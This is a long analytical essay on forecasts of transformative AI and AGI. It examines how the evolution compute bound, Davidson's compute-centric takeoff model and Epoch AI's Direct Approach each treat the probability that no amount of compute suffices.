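People can only look back on a history in which intelligence evolved. Suppose evolution produces intelligence on one planet in a billion. The inhabitants of that planet would still estimate that their own evolution took about 10^41 FLOP, but a developer who reran the process once should expect it to fail. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

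Ege Erdil, who wrote a critique of the evolution estimate, tried to quantify this using a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In the model, life has to pass several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would not normally happen while a planet is habitable. Hanson's median case has about six such steps and one expanding civilisation for every 10^20 planets.

A correction of twenty orders of magnitude would make the bound useless, but Erdil puts it at six or fewer, which places the estimate between 10^41 and 10^47. The smaller correction relies on AI researcher John Schulman's point that many separate runs of evolution are far less likely to succeed than one run as long as all of them combined. In a model with n hard steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a run about 2,000 times longer is 10^20 times more likely to succeed,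 which would move the estimate to about 2 × 10^44. With three steps, the run would have to be about five million times longer for the same gain.

Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model the hard steps are, on average, spread evenly through the history of life, so the last one would have come about 300 million years ago. Erdil argues that the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, after our ancestors split from those of gorillas, so no hard step would fall in that period.

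This works only if the developer can start from an ape. Cotra's total counts compute from the first neurons onward, so a rerun would also have to pass the point 300 million years ago. Any luck before the first neurons, such as in the origin of life, doesn't matter, because a developer would build the first simple nervous systems by hand. That leaves an unknown amount of luck between worms and apes, which can only raise the compute required.

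### Counting joules instead of worms

Erdil proposed another way to estimate evolution's total compute, without counting animals. He treats the whole Earth as a computer with 4 × 10^24 joules of energy available each year. Landauer's principle sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-23 joules at the temperature of space. The Earth's energy would therefore be enough for 10^47 erasures a year.

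He then lowers the estimate to make it more realistic. A FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude. Physical systems are four or five orders of magnitude less efficient than Landauer's limit allows, evolution used only a small part of the energy (two or three orders), and the Earth's surface is a hundred times hotter than space (two more). That leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

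Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a person. They reason that a human gets more computation from a joule than the Earth does on average, since most of the energy that reaches the Earth processes no information, so the human rate should still give an upper bound. One version divides the energy in a day's food by the brain's FLOP, and the other uses only the energy that the brain consumes.

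| Energy conversion | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6.2 × 10^35 | 6.2 × 10^41 | 6.2 × 10^46 |
| Whole human body | 1.8 × 10^35 | 1.8 × 10^37 | 1.7 × 10^40 |
| Human brain | 1.7 × 10^36 | 8.7 × 10^37 | 6.1 × 10^40 |

They recommend the whole-body upper bound, which they round to 2 × 10^40 in their summary, in place of Cotra's 10^41.

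That upper bound is hard to reproduce from the method as they describe it. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, so if their brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, they get 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of the Earth's energy budget is 4 × 10^33 joules, so the total should be about 4 × 10^46 FLOP, more than a million times the published bound. The paper's spreadsheet may apply further reductions for energy that no living thing used, but Erdil's allowance for that is only two or three orders of magnitude, which would leave the bound at 10^43 or higher.

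The result is also odd because Ahuja and Schmidt say the energy approach should capture all the neural activity that Cotra counts and much more, yet its upper bound is about a sixth of her estimate. The gap is well within the error of either figure, but it would be a mistake to read the lower one as a tighter limit. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* came from a project of ten hours a week for two months, and was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as a draft that might not be fully checked.

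Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge how strange the conversion is. They also adapt Cotra's AlphaStar comparison to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as the ancestral population in Cotra's model performed in two seconds.

Even the larger revisions change Cotra's forecast only slightly, because she gives the evolution hypothesis only ten percent of the weight. If its median rose to 10^45 FLOP, almost none of that weight would fall on amounts of compute affordable in 2100, and the model's probability for that year would fall from 78 percent to about 73. Someone whose main reason to expect transformative AI this century was the evolution bound would have to change their mind much more.

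### Having the compute and knowing what to run

A company that could buy 10^41 FLOP would still have to work out how to use it. Karnofsky uses the bound but thinks this is a real gap in the argument for it. Developers have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a system a huge number of tries at the relevant task, which may be prohibitively difficult. Some tasks may not be learnable by trial and error at any scale.

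He accepts Cotra's projection that computation on evolution's scale becomes affordable by 2100, but he gives only about two in three for transformative AI by then, and could sympathise with anything from one in three to 90 percent. He gives 50 percent by 2060. Much of his confidence comes from having eighty years, which is longer than programmable digital computers have existed and leaves people a lot of time to work out what to run. Some of the remaining third covers arrival after 2100, and he also lowers his numbers because he thinks there is a burden of proof on claims like this one, so the third is not his estimate that transformative AI never arrives.

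Under Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter who had worked on benchmarks for language models argued that data and training environments are as serious an obstacle as computation, and that the field had made almost no progress on them in ten years. Another commenter answered that Cotra's ten percent already covers this. They saw two ways that rerunning evolution a billion times could fail: there is some special design that brute search cannot find, or environments are an extremely tight bottleneck. They read Cotra as assigning about half of her ten percent to environments, and invited anyone more worried to raise the figure to 25 percent in her spreadsheet.

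That split comes from the commenter, not Cotra, but it is useful for breaking down the number. It also shows that the environment objection affects the forecast in two ways. An environment that takes a lot of compute to simulate raises the compute requirement but leaves it finite, while one that nobody knows how to build adds to the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI.

In a 2021 thought experiment, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considers the same gap at a less extreme scale. He asks what developers could build with the ideas they already have if they suddenly had twelve orders of magnitude more computation. Karnofsky cites the experiment for his intuition that developers will one day be "swimming in compute". Twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training run is roughly 10^35 FLOP, and about half of the probability in Cotra's distribution lies at or below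 that level.

The thought experiment is more useful than the evolution estimate for limiting the probability of "never", because people can picture specific projects at 10^35 FLOP and argue about whether they would work. Forecasters must divide whatever probability they don't give to success at that scale among the long-horizon hypothesis, the evolution hypothesis and "never". Someone who answers 75 percent can put at most 25 percent on "never", and less if they take the larger finite requirements seriously. The answer still depends on a judgement about what researchers would think of, which the literal rerun of evolution was supposed to make unnecessary.

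### Whether the bound informs a forecast

Yudkowsky argues that evolution's total compute has no bearing on how much human researchers will need, because they will use computation so differently from natural selection. As an analogy, he notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that artificial general intelligence will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also objects that a bound on the compute for a given design assumes the design works at all. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods then in use, would level off not far above GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

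Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI performance rose steadily with power use, machines were coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use for the first time, and insect-like abilities had appeared at about insect levels of power. He thinks computation meets the equivalent conditions. He thought something fairly close to the GPT architecture was a strong contender, though he did not claim that the exact architecture would be enough, and he thought decades of further work would fill in the rest. A slightly modified version of the claim Yudkowsky called probably false seemed to him "tentative and probably true".

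Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against anyone who uses 10^41 to find a date, because facts about worms don't show when a different method will succeed. It is weaker against a forecaster who only wants to know how much probability to leave for "never", because that forecaster needs a fallback that works, even if AI development doesn't resemble evolution. One commenter thought Yudkowsky would probably accept a complete simulation of evolution as an upper bound, but would add that the true figure is so large, and the necessary level of detail so uncertain, that it is useless for dates. That figure again depends on how much compute it takes to simulate the world. Developers have since gone well past GPT-4, partly by adding methods such as test-time compute, so whether Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT was wrong depends on what counts as the same design.

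The most direct argument about the bound took place in the comments under Karnofsky's reply. The participants used the figure from Yudkowsky's critique, 10^43 FLOP, which is a hundred times Cotra's. One participant had calculated that a swarm of solar-powered computers around the Sun would need about a year to perform that much computation. Yudkowsky asked what anyone could conclude about dates from such a number, arguing that transformative AI, if it comes, will come long before that much computation is possible.

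A defender of the bound answered with an analogy. Suppose every government bans AI experiments more than ten times larger than the current largest, and then someone proves that a run a hundred times larger would be enough for transformative AI. Forecasts should move earlier even though nobody will ever do that run, because a run ten times larger may well be enough after another decade of research. The critic accepted this for a factor of ten, since researchers often make an algorithm that much more efficient. But the critic argued that a factor of 10^10 almost always comes from switching to a different class of algorithm, and that the compute the old algorithm needs is then little evidence of how much the new one needs.

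The defender argued that anyone who doubts that 10^43 is a soft upper bound must believe that a giant technology company with that much computation, billions of dollars and several years would still need the kind of new idea that comes along every one to three decades. The defender found this unreasonable and thought at least 90 percent of the probability should lie below 10^43. This is slightly more optimistic than Cotra, who puts ten percent of the probability beyond all her hypotheses and also places part of the evolution hypothesis above 10^43.

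The critic asked whether anything would change if the estimate had been 10^60 FLOP. Another commenter said it would, because a forecaster who knows nothing else should spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between current runs and the limit. Each order of magnitude gets about 5 percent if there are about twenty of them, and about 2.5 percent if there are forty. The commenter also defended the rule in general, arguing that if a task is possible with 10^43 FLOP and impossible with 10^23, a reasonable first guess is a 50 percent chance that it is possible with 10^33. Savings as large as the step from 10^40 to 10^30 seemed to them routine in algorithm design.

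Halving the probability of every order of magnitude is a large change for a forecaster with no other evidence, but few forecasters are in that position. Cotra's distribution rests mainly on her neural network hypotheses, which would not change if evolution's total turned out to be 10^60. The even split also gives no probability to "never", because it assumes that the method at the top of the range works. A forecaster who reserves ten percent for "never" would give each order of magnitude 4.5 or 2.25 percent, rather than 5 or 2.5.

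The critic's last objection concerns that assumption. Neural networks might improve and then level off below what is needed, however large they become. The compute needed to rerun evolution would not be an upper bound for them, because evolution is a different algorithm. This does not undermine Cotra's argument, since she counts success by any method at a given amount of computation. It does matter to a forecaster who defines "never" as the failure of current methods, because a successful rerun of evolution would then be a new method, which belongs in G(t). A proof that it works at 10^41 FLOP would not change that forecaster's q.

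## Davidson's takeoff model (2023): some amount of compute is assumed to suffice

Cotra had to defend a probability that no amount of compute is enough. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, borrows most of her distribution over compute requirements but assumes that some amount would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), even with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Specifically, he assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI if they had suddenly had that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it. In his model, better algorithms only lower the amount required, and developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches, without finding a new paradigm.

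Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. This is a more demanding milestone than transformative AI. Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the speed of takeoff, and the assumption that some amount of compute suffices is fairly harmless for that purpose. But the model also gives a date for full automation and a probability that it comes before 2100, and those figures depend much more on the assumption.

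### How automation raises the supply of compute

In Davidson's model, AI systems that fall short of AGI speed up growth in the supply of compute, whereas in Cotra's model supply follows a curve that she fixes in advance.

Davidson's best guess is that a training run of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would produce AGI, and that 10^32 would produce AI able to perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap, and thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can perform. It then tests whether there is enough compute to run AI in place of the people doing those tasks, and updates the growth of spending, hardware and software.

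Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate 6 percent of tasks. Spending on chips then doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Research budgets grow too. He estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

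If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises research output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Under Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit total output, the factor can reach 1/(1 − x)^3 when plenty of AI systems work on the automated tasks. The range is 1.25 to 1.95 at 20 percent automation and 4 to 64 at 75 percent. Faster research makes the next training run larger, and a larger run automates more tasks. In his simulations, this feedback cuts the time from 20 percent to full automation by a factor of about 2.5.

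The effect is largest when the requirement is large. Davidson compares his dates with Cotra's at three fixed requirements:

| Requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Cotra's model: transformative AI | Davidson's model: full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

(He lists the difference in the last row as eight years, though the dates are twelve years apart.)

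Raising the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP delays Cotra's date by twelve years and Davidson's by six. Davidson assumes that the gap between AI that performs 20 percent of tasks and AGI widens as the requirement for AGI grows. The 20 percent level therefore needs 10^33 FLOP in the last row, only ten times more than in the middle one. AI at that level then helps to close the remaining gap of six orders of magnitude. He explains the wider gap in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the study. If AGI needs 10^38 FLOP or more, it probably needs long-horizon training, while short-horizon training could still produce a lot of economic value before then.

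Davidson's model supports a smaller tail. In it, supply only has to reach the level at which AI does trillions of dollars' worth of work, whereas a simple extrapolation requires supply to reach 10^39 FLOP. He concludes that avoiding AGI by 2060 would probably take both a very large requirement and a narrow gap between that level and the full requirement. The formula F(S(t)) no longer works, because supply now depends on the requirement. The forecaster instead has to simulate many worlds, each with its own requirement R and its own supply, and count those in which supply has passed R by year t.

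In Davidson's model, developers can also make up for a training run that is too small by letting the trained system think for longer. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and choosing the best one helped as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. He calculates that by the time a run of 10^36 FLOP is possible, there would be enough compute to run about ten trillion AGIs, leaving plenty for longer thinking. He estimates that this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

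None of this helps if the requirement is infinite. Automation might lead researchers to a new method, which would raise G(t), but Davidson's model does not include new methods. The feedback from automation should therefore lower the probability that a large finite requirement is out of reach, but it should not change q.

A modelling choice also speeds up progress towards a large requirement. One critic who read the code found that the size of the gap determines every threshold below 20 percent. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for AGI from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and keeps the 20 percent threshold at 10^32. The threshold for 5 percent automation then falls from about 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier, even though the easy tasks are no easier to automate. When the critic removed this link, the time from 20 percent to full automation rose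 from 8.6 years to 11.

### The requirement distribution and the four percent

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes its distribution over training requirements as the "most subjective factor" in the framework. Davidson took the distribution from Cotra, whose median for transformative AI is about 10^35 FLOP, and added one order of magnitude because AGI is harder than transformative AI, which gives a median of about 10^36 FLOP.

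His summary and the full report both state this figure in terms of 2020 algorithms. The online version of the model labels it "2022 algorithms", after the year the simulation starts. The 2020 label is correct, since Cotra's figure refers to 2020 and Davidson only multiplied it by ten. Two years of algorithmic progress amounts to less than a factor of two at the rate he assumed, a doubling every two and a half years, but a factor of nine at Epoch AI's later estimate of 3.0 times a year.

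Davidson puts no probability on his premise being false. The closest he comes is a footnote saying, without giving a reason, that he reduced the probability of needing "more compute than evolution" from Cotra's 10 percent to 4 percent. That is close to the 3 percent that Cotra's own spreadsheet reaches in 2100, which may be its source. A requirement greater than evolution's could still be finite, in which case the premise would hold even though nobody could afford the run.

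Davidson says little else about the upper end of the distribution, but we can roughly reconstruct it from Cotra's weights. Adding an order of magnitude moves the median of the evolution hypothesis to 10^42 FLOP. If Davidson spread the six percentage points he took from "more than evolution" over the other hypotheses in proportion to their weights, evolution's weight rises to almost 11 percent. Half of that weight and the 4 percent left on "more than evolution" lie above 10^42 FLOP, so the 90th percentile of the requirement is somewhere near 10^42. This reconstruction puts a fifth to a quarter of the probability above 10^39 FLOP.

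### What the simulation gives for 2100

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, each drawing a requirement from this distribution and most other inputs from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value. He repeated this with a much lower requirement distribution for readers who find a median of 10^36 too high.

| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement about 10^36 FLOP | Full automation, median requirement about 10^31 FLOP |
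|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% | ≥ 2100 | 2054 |
| 99% | ≥ 2100 | ≥ 2100 |

With the higher requirements, 89 percent of the runs reach full economic automation before 2100. The simulation stops in 2100 and puts all other runs in the category "≥ 2100", whether they would have finished in 2101, growth had stalled for good, or they had drawn a requirement beyond evolution's. The model's probability of "never" is therefore at most 11 percent, and the output doesn't show how many of the unfinished runs would never finish.

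The average date has the same problem. The model's results give a mean of 2051, but a mean needs a date for every run, including the unfinished ones. A rough reconstruction from the percentiles gives 2051 only if the unfinished runs are counted as finishing in 2100. The true mean is later, and if any run would never finish, the mean does not exist.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a guide to the online version, gives a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, conditional on AGI before 2100. Excluding the runs that don't reach AGI by then should make the median earlier, at about 2041, so the 2045 figure probably comes from a different version of the inputs.

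Davidson's model gives 89 percent by 2100, eleven points more than Cotra's 78 percent. Suppose that, as in her model, none of the cases that need more compute than evolution used arrives this century. Then 93 percent of Davidson's remaining cases arrive by 2100 (89 points of 96), against 87 percent of Cotra's. If he had kept her 10 percent for the cases beyond evolution, his model would have given about 83 percent by 2100. Roughly half of the gain therefore comes from the footnote that lowers this share to 4 percent. The rest comes from automation and higher spending, which also had to make up for a harder milestone.

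Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by ten years and moves the 90th percentile much further, from some date after 2100 to 2054. Between 1 and 10 percent of the runs still fail to finish by 2100. A forecaster who preferred this variant would report a much smaller tail without having learned anything about whether some amount of compute suffices, because all the evidence for a median of 10^31 concerns how large a sufficient amount would be. Davidson's summary has no matching variant with a higher median.

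### Whether the premise is the question

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five arguments for later median dates, one of which is that some problems cannot be overcome within today's methods and need new breakthroughs. If that is right, the dispute is over Davidson's assumption that some amount of compute suffices, and better estimates of spending or chip production would not help settle it.

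The critic who examined the code also imagined a world in which AI automates the easier tasks, a shortage of high-quality data holds up the harder ones, and investors lose interest. The critic argued that the simulations give no reason to think this world unlikely, because the model has no variable for data.

Davidson had already conceded much of this. His list of assumptions and limitations begins with the premise and includes the missing data. In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, he names the need for new algorithmic paradigms as a bottleneck he left out. His defence has to be that the model is conditional. That is a good defence of his estimates of takeoff speed, which he labels as conditional on full automation by 2100, but he puts no such label on the 89 percent. Someone who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the premise is false, and expects no other route this century, should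 replace the four percent with 25, which lowers the 89 percent to about 70. A 50 percent chance lowers it to about 46, which is too low to give a median date.

In the forum version of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson also offers conclusions for readers who reject the framework. One is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI, because weaker systems have longer to help. The critic replied that this holds only if slow takeoff and late AGI have unrelated causes, and that serious obstacles to automating the harder tasks could cause both. When the critic ran Davidson's model with a wider gap, stronger research bottlenecks and no tradeoff between training and thinking time, it gave a slower takeoff and later AGI.

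This objection matters for the tail because Davidson's model relies on a wide gap to make very large compute requirements reachable. If the gap is wide because the last tasks are unusually hard to automate, the early automation he counts on may speed up everything except progress on those tasks.

### The 2025 rerun

John Crox's rerun changed two inputs and moved the date for full automation to about 2030. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12, following Epoch AI's data. (Alexander reports slightly different figures.) He also lowered the compute requirement for full automation. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, full automation takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1 percent of tasks, so Crox's estimate implies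 a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, this time measured in 2022 algorithms.

The faster growth alone moves the model's date from 2040, the interactive version's default, to late 2034. The lower requirement alone moves it to 2032, and the two together move it to late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average of three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035.

Crox's rerun gives no tail probability to compare with Davidson's 11 percent, because he assigned each scenario a single finite compute requirement and did not say how likely each scenario was. He compares the conservative scenario, which assumes a requirement of 10^35 FLOP and a sharp slowdown in both hardware and algorithmic progress, to deep learning hitting a wall. Even in that scenario, AI automates practically all tasks by about 2036.

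His way of estimating the requirement could not have produced "never" either, because it extrapolates from what AI can do now along a curve that is assumed to reach 100 percent automation. Useful research assistance at 10^27 effective FLOP is good evidence that partial automation doesn't need an enormous run, but much weaker evidence about the compute needed for the last tasks. Crox mentions that the gap from 1 percent to full automation could be twelve orders of magnitude instead of six, in which case the same observation implies a requirement of about 2 × 10^38 effective FLOP.

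He also expects limits on energy, data and communication within data centres to cap the physical compute of training runs somewhere between 10^29 and 10^31 FLOP. If the requirement were 2 × 10^38, algorithmic progress would have to supply at least seven orders of magnitude, which would take about fifteen years at 3.0 times a year, if that rate lasted. A full simulation with Crox's growth rates would therefore probably leave fewer finite requirements unmet in 2100. The four percent would not change if those cases represent an infinite requirement.

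## Epoch's Direct Approach (2023): no "never" term, nine percent left after 2100

Davidson had to assume that some amount of compute is enough for AGI. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to calculate such an amount for transformative AI from scaling laws, the measured trends in how language models improve as they grow. They called the method the Direct Approach because it uses scaling laws directly to estimate the compute required. Epoch AI, where both worked, combined it with projections of spending, chips and algorithms. The resulting forecast gives a 57 percent probability of transformative AI by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. The model makes no allowance for the chance that scaling never works, so the remaining nine percent does not measure that chance.

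### How long a language model can pass for a person

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law:

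L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A, B, α and β are constants. The last two terms shrink as the network and its training data grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E as the unpredictability of human writing, which even a perfect imitator could not remove.

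On that reading, L − E measures how far the language model's writing differs from a person's. A judge who knows how likely a person and the model each are to produce every token can read a text one token at a time and update the odds on which of them wrote it. Each token moves the logarithm of the odds towards the right answer by L − E on average. The judge therefore needs about ln(r)/(L − E) tokens to reach odds of r to one, so halving L − E doubles the number of tokens needed.

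Human judges miss most of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs s times as many tokens as the ideal judge, and call s the slowdown factor. A larger s means a worse judge, which makes the machine's task easier.

If developers divide their compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, the gap shrinks as a power of training compute. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, gives it as 1070/C^0.154, where C is the compute in FLOP. The number of tokens a judge needs is then:

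k = s × ln(r) × C^0.154 / 1070

A hundred times more compute roughly doubles k, so a tenfold increase in the required length of text takes about three million times more compute.

The final step is to assume that a system nobody can distinguish from an expert is at least as competent as the expert. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate this with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, and nearly all games end sooner, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

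Epoch AI chose writing scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, as the task to represent transformative AI. A poll of its staff gave an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required length. The poll's median slowdown factor was 53, with 70 percent of the probability between about 10 and 290. The middle values, 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53, give a requirement of about 10^34 FLOP when the judge stops at odds of ten to one.

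Nobody had measured the slowdown factor when the staff answered the poll. Liu later estimated it from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Players were right 60 to 70 percent of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown of 5 to 14. The estimate is rough because the game used several language models and Liu had a compute figure only for GPT-4. A trained expert with tools should be a better judge than a player, which would make the factor even smaller and the requirement larger.

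### Lowering the bound

The result is an upper bound because a system can be competent without imitating humans. A Go program can beat every human and still play moves no human would choose. Developers may also find a more efficient way to automate research than training a system to copy researchers. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" because it is only reasonably confident that the requirement is no higher than the bound for a given set of inputs.

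Epoch AI then made two adjustments. The raw distribution put some probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used. To correct this, Barnett and Besiroglu treated the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as runs get larger, and updated on its not having happened in eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. They preferred this to cutting off everything below 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest run at the time, because someone who sees that 10^25 is nowhere near enough should also doubt 10^26. The update moves probability from small compute requirements to larger ones, all of them finite. In Cotra's model, some of that probability would have gone to the ten percent beyond every hypothesis.

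Epoch AI's other adjustment brings the upper bound closer to a best guess by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. The table applies this to three combinations of text length and judge, using Liu's formula and leaving out the update on history.

| Required text and slowdown factor | Requirement from the scaling law (FLOP) | After the 5/7 adjustment (FLOP) |
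|---|---|---|
| 21,000 tokens, slowdown 53 | 2 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^31 |
| 21,000 tokens, slowdown 10 | 8 × 10^38 | 9 × 10^34 |
| 222,000 tokens, slowdown 10 | 3 × 10^45 | 5 × 10^39 |

Epoch AI justifies the adjustment by arguing that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as deep learning with models of this kind remains the dominant approach. That fits the first row, where the adjustment lowers the requirement by less than three orders of magnitude, but in the last row the requirement falls by almost six. The adjustment is therefore largest in the part of the distribution that determines the probability for 2100.

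### Where the nine percent comes from

Like Davidson, Epoch AI runs its model many times and counts the runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by a given year. It samples a new requirement, growth rates and limits for each run. Every requirement is finite, so the nine percent consists of runs in which effective compute is still below the requirement in 2100.

Supply starts at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, from a training run that costs $61 million. Spending roughly triples each year, and with better chips and algorithms effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would pass 10^40 before 2040 and exceed almost any requirement the model draws. Three limits prevent this:

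- **Spending** cannot exceed a fixed share of gross world product, which is between 0.0137 and 1.46 percent in 80 percent of runs. The median is about 0.14 percent. If the world economy grows 1.9 percent a year, that comes to roughly $700 billion in 2100.
- **Algorithms** can improve only up to a total gain that differs from run to run. The median is about five orders of magnitude, and the 80 percent interval runs from about two to twelve.
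- **Hardware specialisation**, the gain from designing chips for AI, stops at a factor of 250. (The published formula takes the larger of two numbers where it should take the smaller, which would turn the cap into a minimum. This is probably a misprint.)

When chips stop improving, their owners also keep them longer, up to twelve years instead of about three, which gives four times as much compute per dollar. With the median limits and $700 billion of spending, effective compute in 2100 is about 5 × 10^37 FLOP, plus whatever ordinary progress in graphics chips adds. That is over a million times the requirement in the first row of the table, but about a hundredth of the requirement in the last row.

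The limits on compute supply vary as much as the requirements do. A run that draws an algorithmic gain of twelve orders of magnitude easily meets the requirement in the last row. In a run with low draws for both spending and algorithms, supply stops near 5 × 10^33 FLOP, too little even for the middle row. The nine percent consists of runs in which the limit is below the requirement.

Liu's calculation shows how much the limits matter. Using the same scaling law with a slowdown of 10, Liu estimates that training a system whose writing passes for human over a 4,000-word paper would take about 4 × 10^34 FLOP. At the price of GPT-4's training, that would cost $2 × 10^16, or 200 years of world output. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, but the calculation holds chips and algorithms at their 2023 level. If both improve up to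 Epoch AI's median limits, the same run costs about $500 million. The two forecasts use the same scaling law but differ in how much future improvement they include, and Liu would count a better architecture as something other than a scaled-up GPT.

The probability left after 2100 has varied considerably between versions of the model. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar got an 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 from the 2023 default settings, and 66 percent with the superforecasters' much slower growth rates. At those rates the largest training run costs only about $20 billion in 2100, so much of the remaining 34 percent comes from runs still far from their limits. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports 79 percent by 2100 from the interactive version, with a median of 2033.

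Epoch AI's page now gives a 91 percent probability by 2100 and a median of 2029. Epoch AI raised the growth rates in October 2023, but this can hardly explain the eleven-point rise in the 2100 figure, because spending reaches its limit in the 2040s even at the older rates. The 5/7 adjustment, introduced in July 2023, is a more likely cause if the earlier readings left it out. In that case, it cut the probability left after 2100 by about half.

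Refitting the scaling law also changes the estimate. In 2024 Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit from the published charts and found that the original constants did not match the data. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into an older version of the model, the median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and the probability of transformative AI by 2100 rose from 83 to 89 percent.

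Epoch AI notes that the nine percent may be too high because its model extends past trends and leaves out the effect of AI on research, which in Davidson's model makes large requirements easier to reach. Extrapolations that leave out this effect tend to overstate the chance of very late dates.

### The change of January 2024

Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled its distribution of arrival years to sum to one between 2023 and 2100, so its charts showed when transformative AI would arrive if it arrived this century. The table shows how that rescaling would change the current figures.

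| | Current figures | Rescaled to this century |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 57% | 63% |
| Probability by 2050 | 85% | 93% |
| Probability by 2100 | 91% | 100% |
| Year in which the probability reaches 90% | 2084 | before 2050 |

The probabilities for 2030 and 2050 rise by six and eight points, which is less than the uncertainty about almost any input, but the 90 percent date moves by more than thirty years. The earlier part of the curve was about right, but someone who used the chart to find a date by which transformative AI was nearly certain would have been badly misled.

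The rescaling may have affected only the charts, since a rescaled distribution must reach 100 percent in 2100 and Hadshar's reading of the default settings was only 80 percent.

### The first dates

The model gives transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2029. By October 2026 no AI system had changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. This counts only slightly against the model, because an event with a 10 percent probability usually doesn't happen.

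The model's forecast of effective compute has held up. Growth of tenfold a year from 2023 gives a little under 10^27 effective FLOP in late 2024, and Crox put the systems of that time at about 10^27. If the model has been wrong so far, the error is in its estimate of the compute required. The 5/7 adjustment contributes to that error because it lowers very large requirements but also crowds smaller ones together just above 10^25. For example, it moves a requirement of 10^28 to 10^27.

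The next few years are a harder test of the model, because it adds about ten points of probability a year between 2025 and 2029. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2030, only 43 points will remain, and the nine percent left after 2100 will become about 21 percent. If it has not arrived by 2050, the figure will be 60 percent.

### What the model would do if scaling failed

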